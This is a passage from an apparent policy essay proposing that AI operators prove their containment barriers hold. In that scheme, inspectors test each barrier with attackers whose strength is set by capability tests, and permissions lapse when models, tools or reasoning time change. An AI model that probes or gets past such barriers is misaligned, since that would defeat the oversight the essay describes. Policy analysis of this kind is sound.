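The proof goes out of date, however, so a permission should lapse when the operator switches to a more capable model, adds a tool or lets the agent reason for much longer. Hogue-Spears similarly warns companies that retraining a model or connecting it to a new tool can take it past a threshold that nobody considered in the original filing.

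Capability tests would therefore still be necessary, but inspectors would use the results to choose how strong an attacker to use when testing an operator's barrier, rather than regulators using them to decide whether a developer may release a model. If the tests overestimated the model, the operator would waste some money on an unnecessarily strong barrier, which is a much smaller mistake than wrongly banning a useful model. Underestimating the model would be as dangerous as under any other law, which is a reason to set the requirements well above what the tests suggest.

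Operators would also press for easier proofs, especially if competitors abroad faced none. A government could resist some of this pressure by having inspectors report to a public body and by publishing the results of failed tests. It would be harder to resist a company that provided an essential service and claimed it needed wider permissions to do so.

For the microbe, the law would have to require proof about the people and the laboratory rather than the microbe itself. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot prove that it controls the model, so before publication it would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that people could not restore that ability cheaply.
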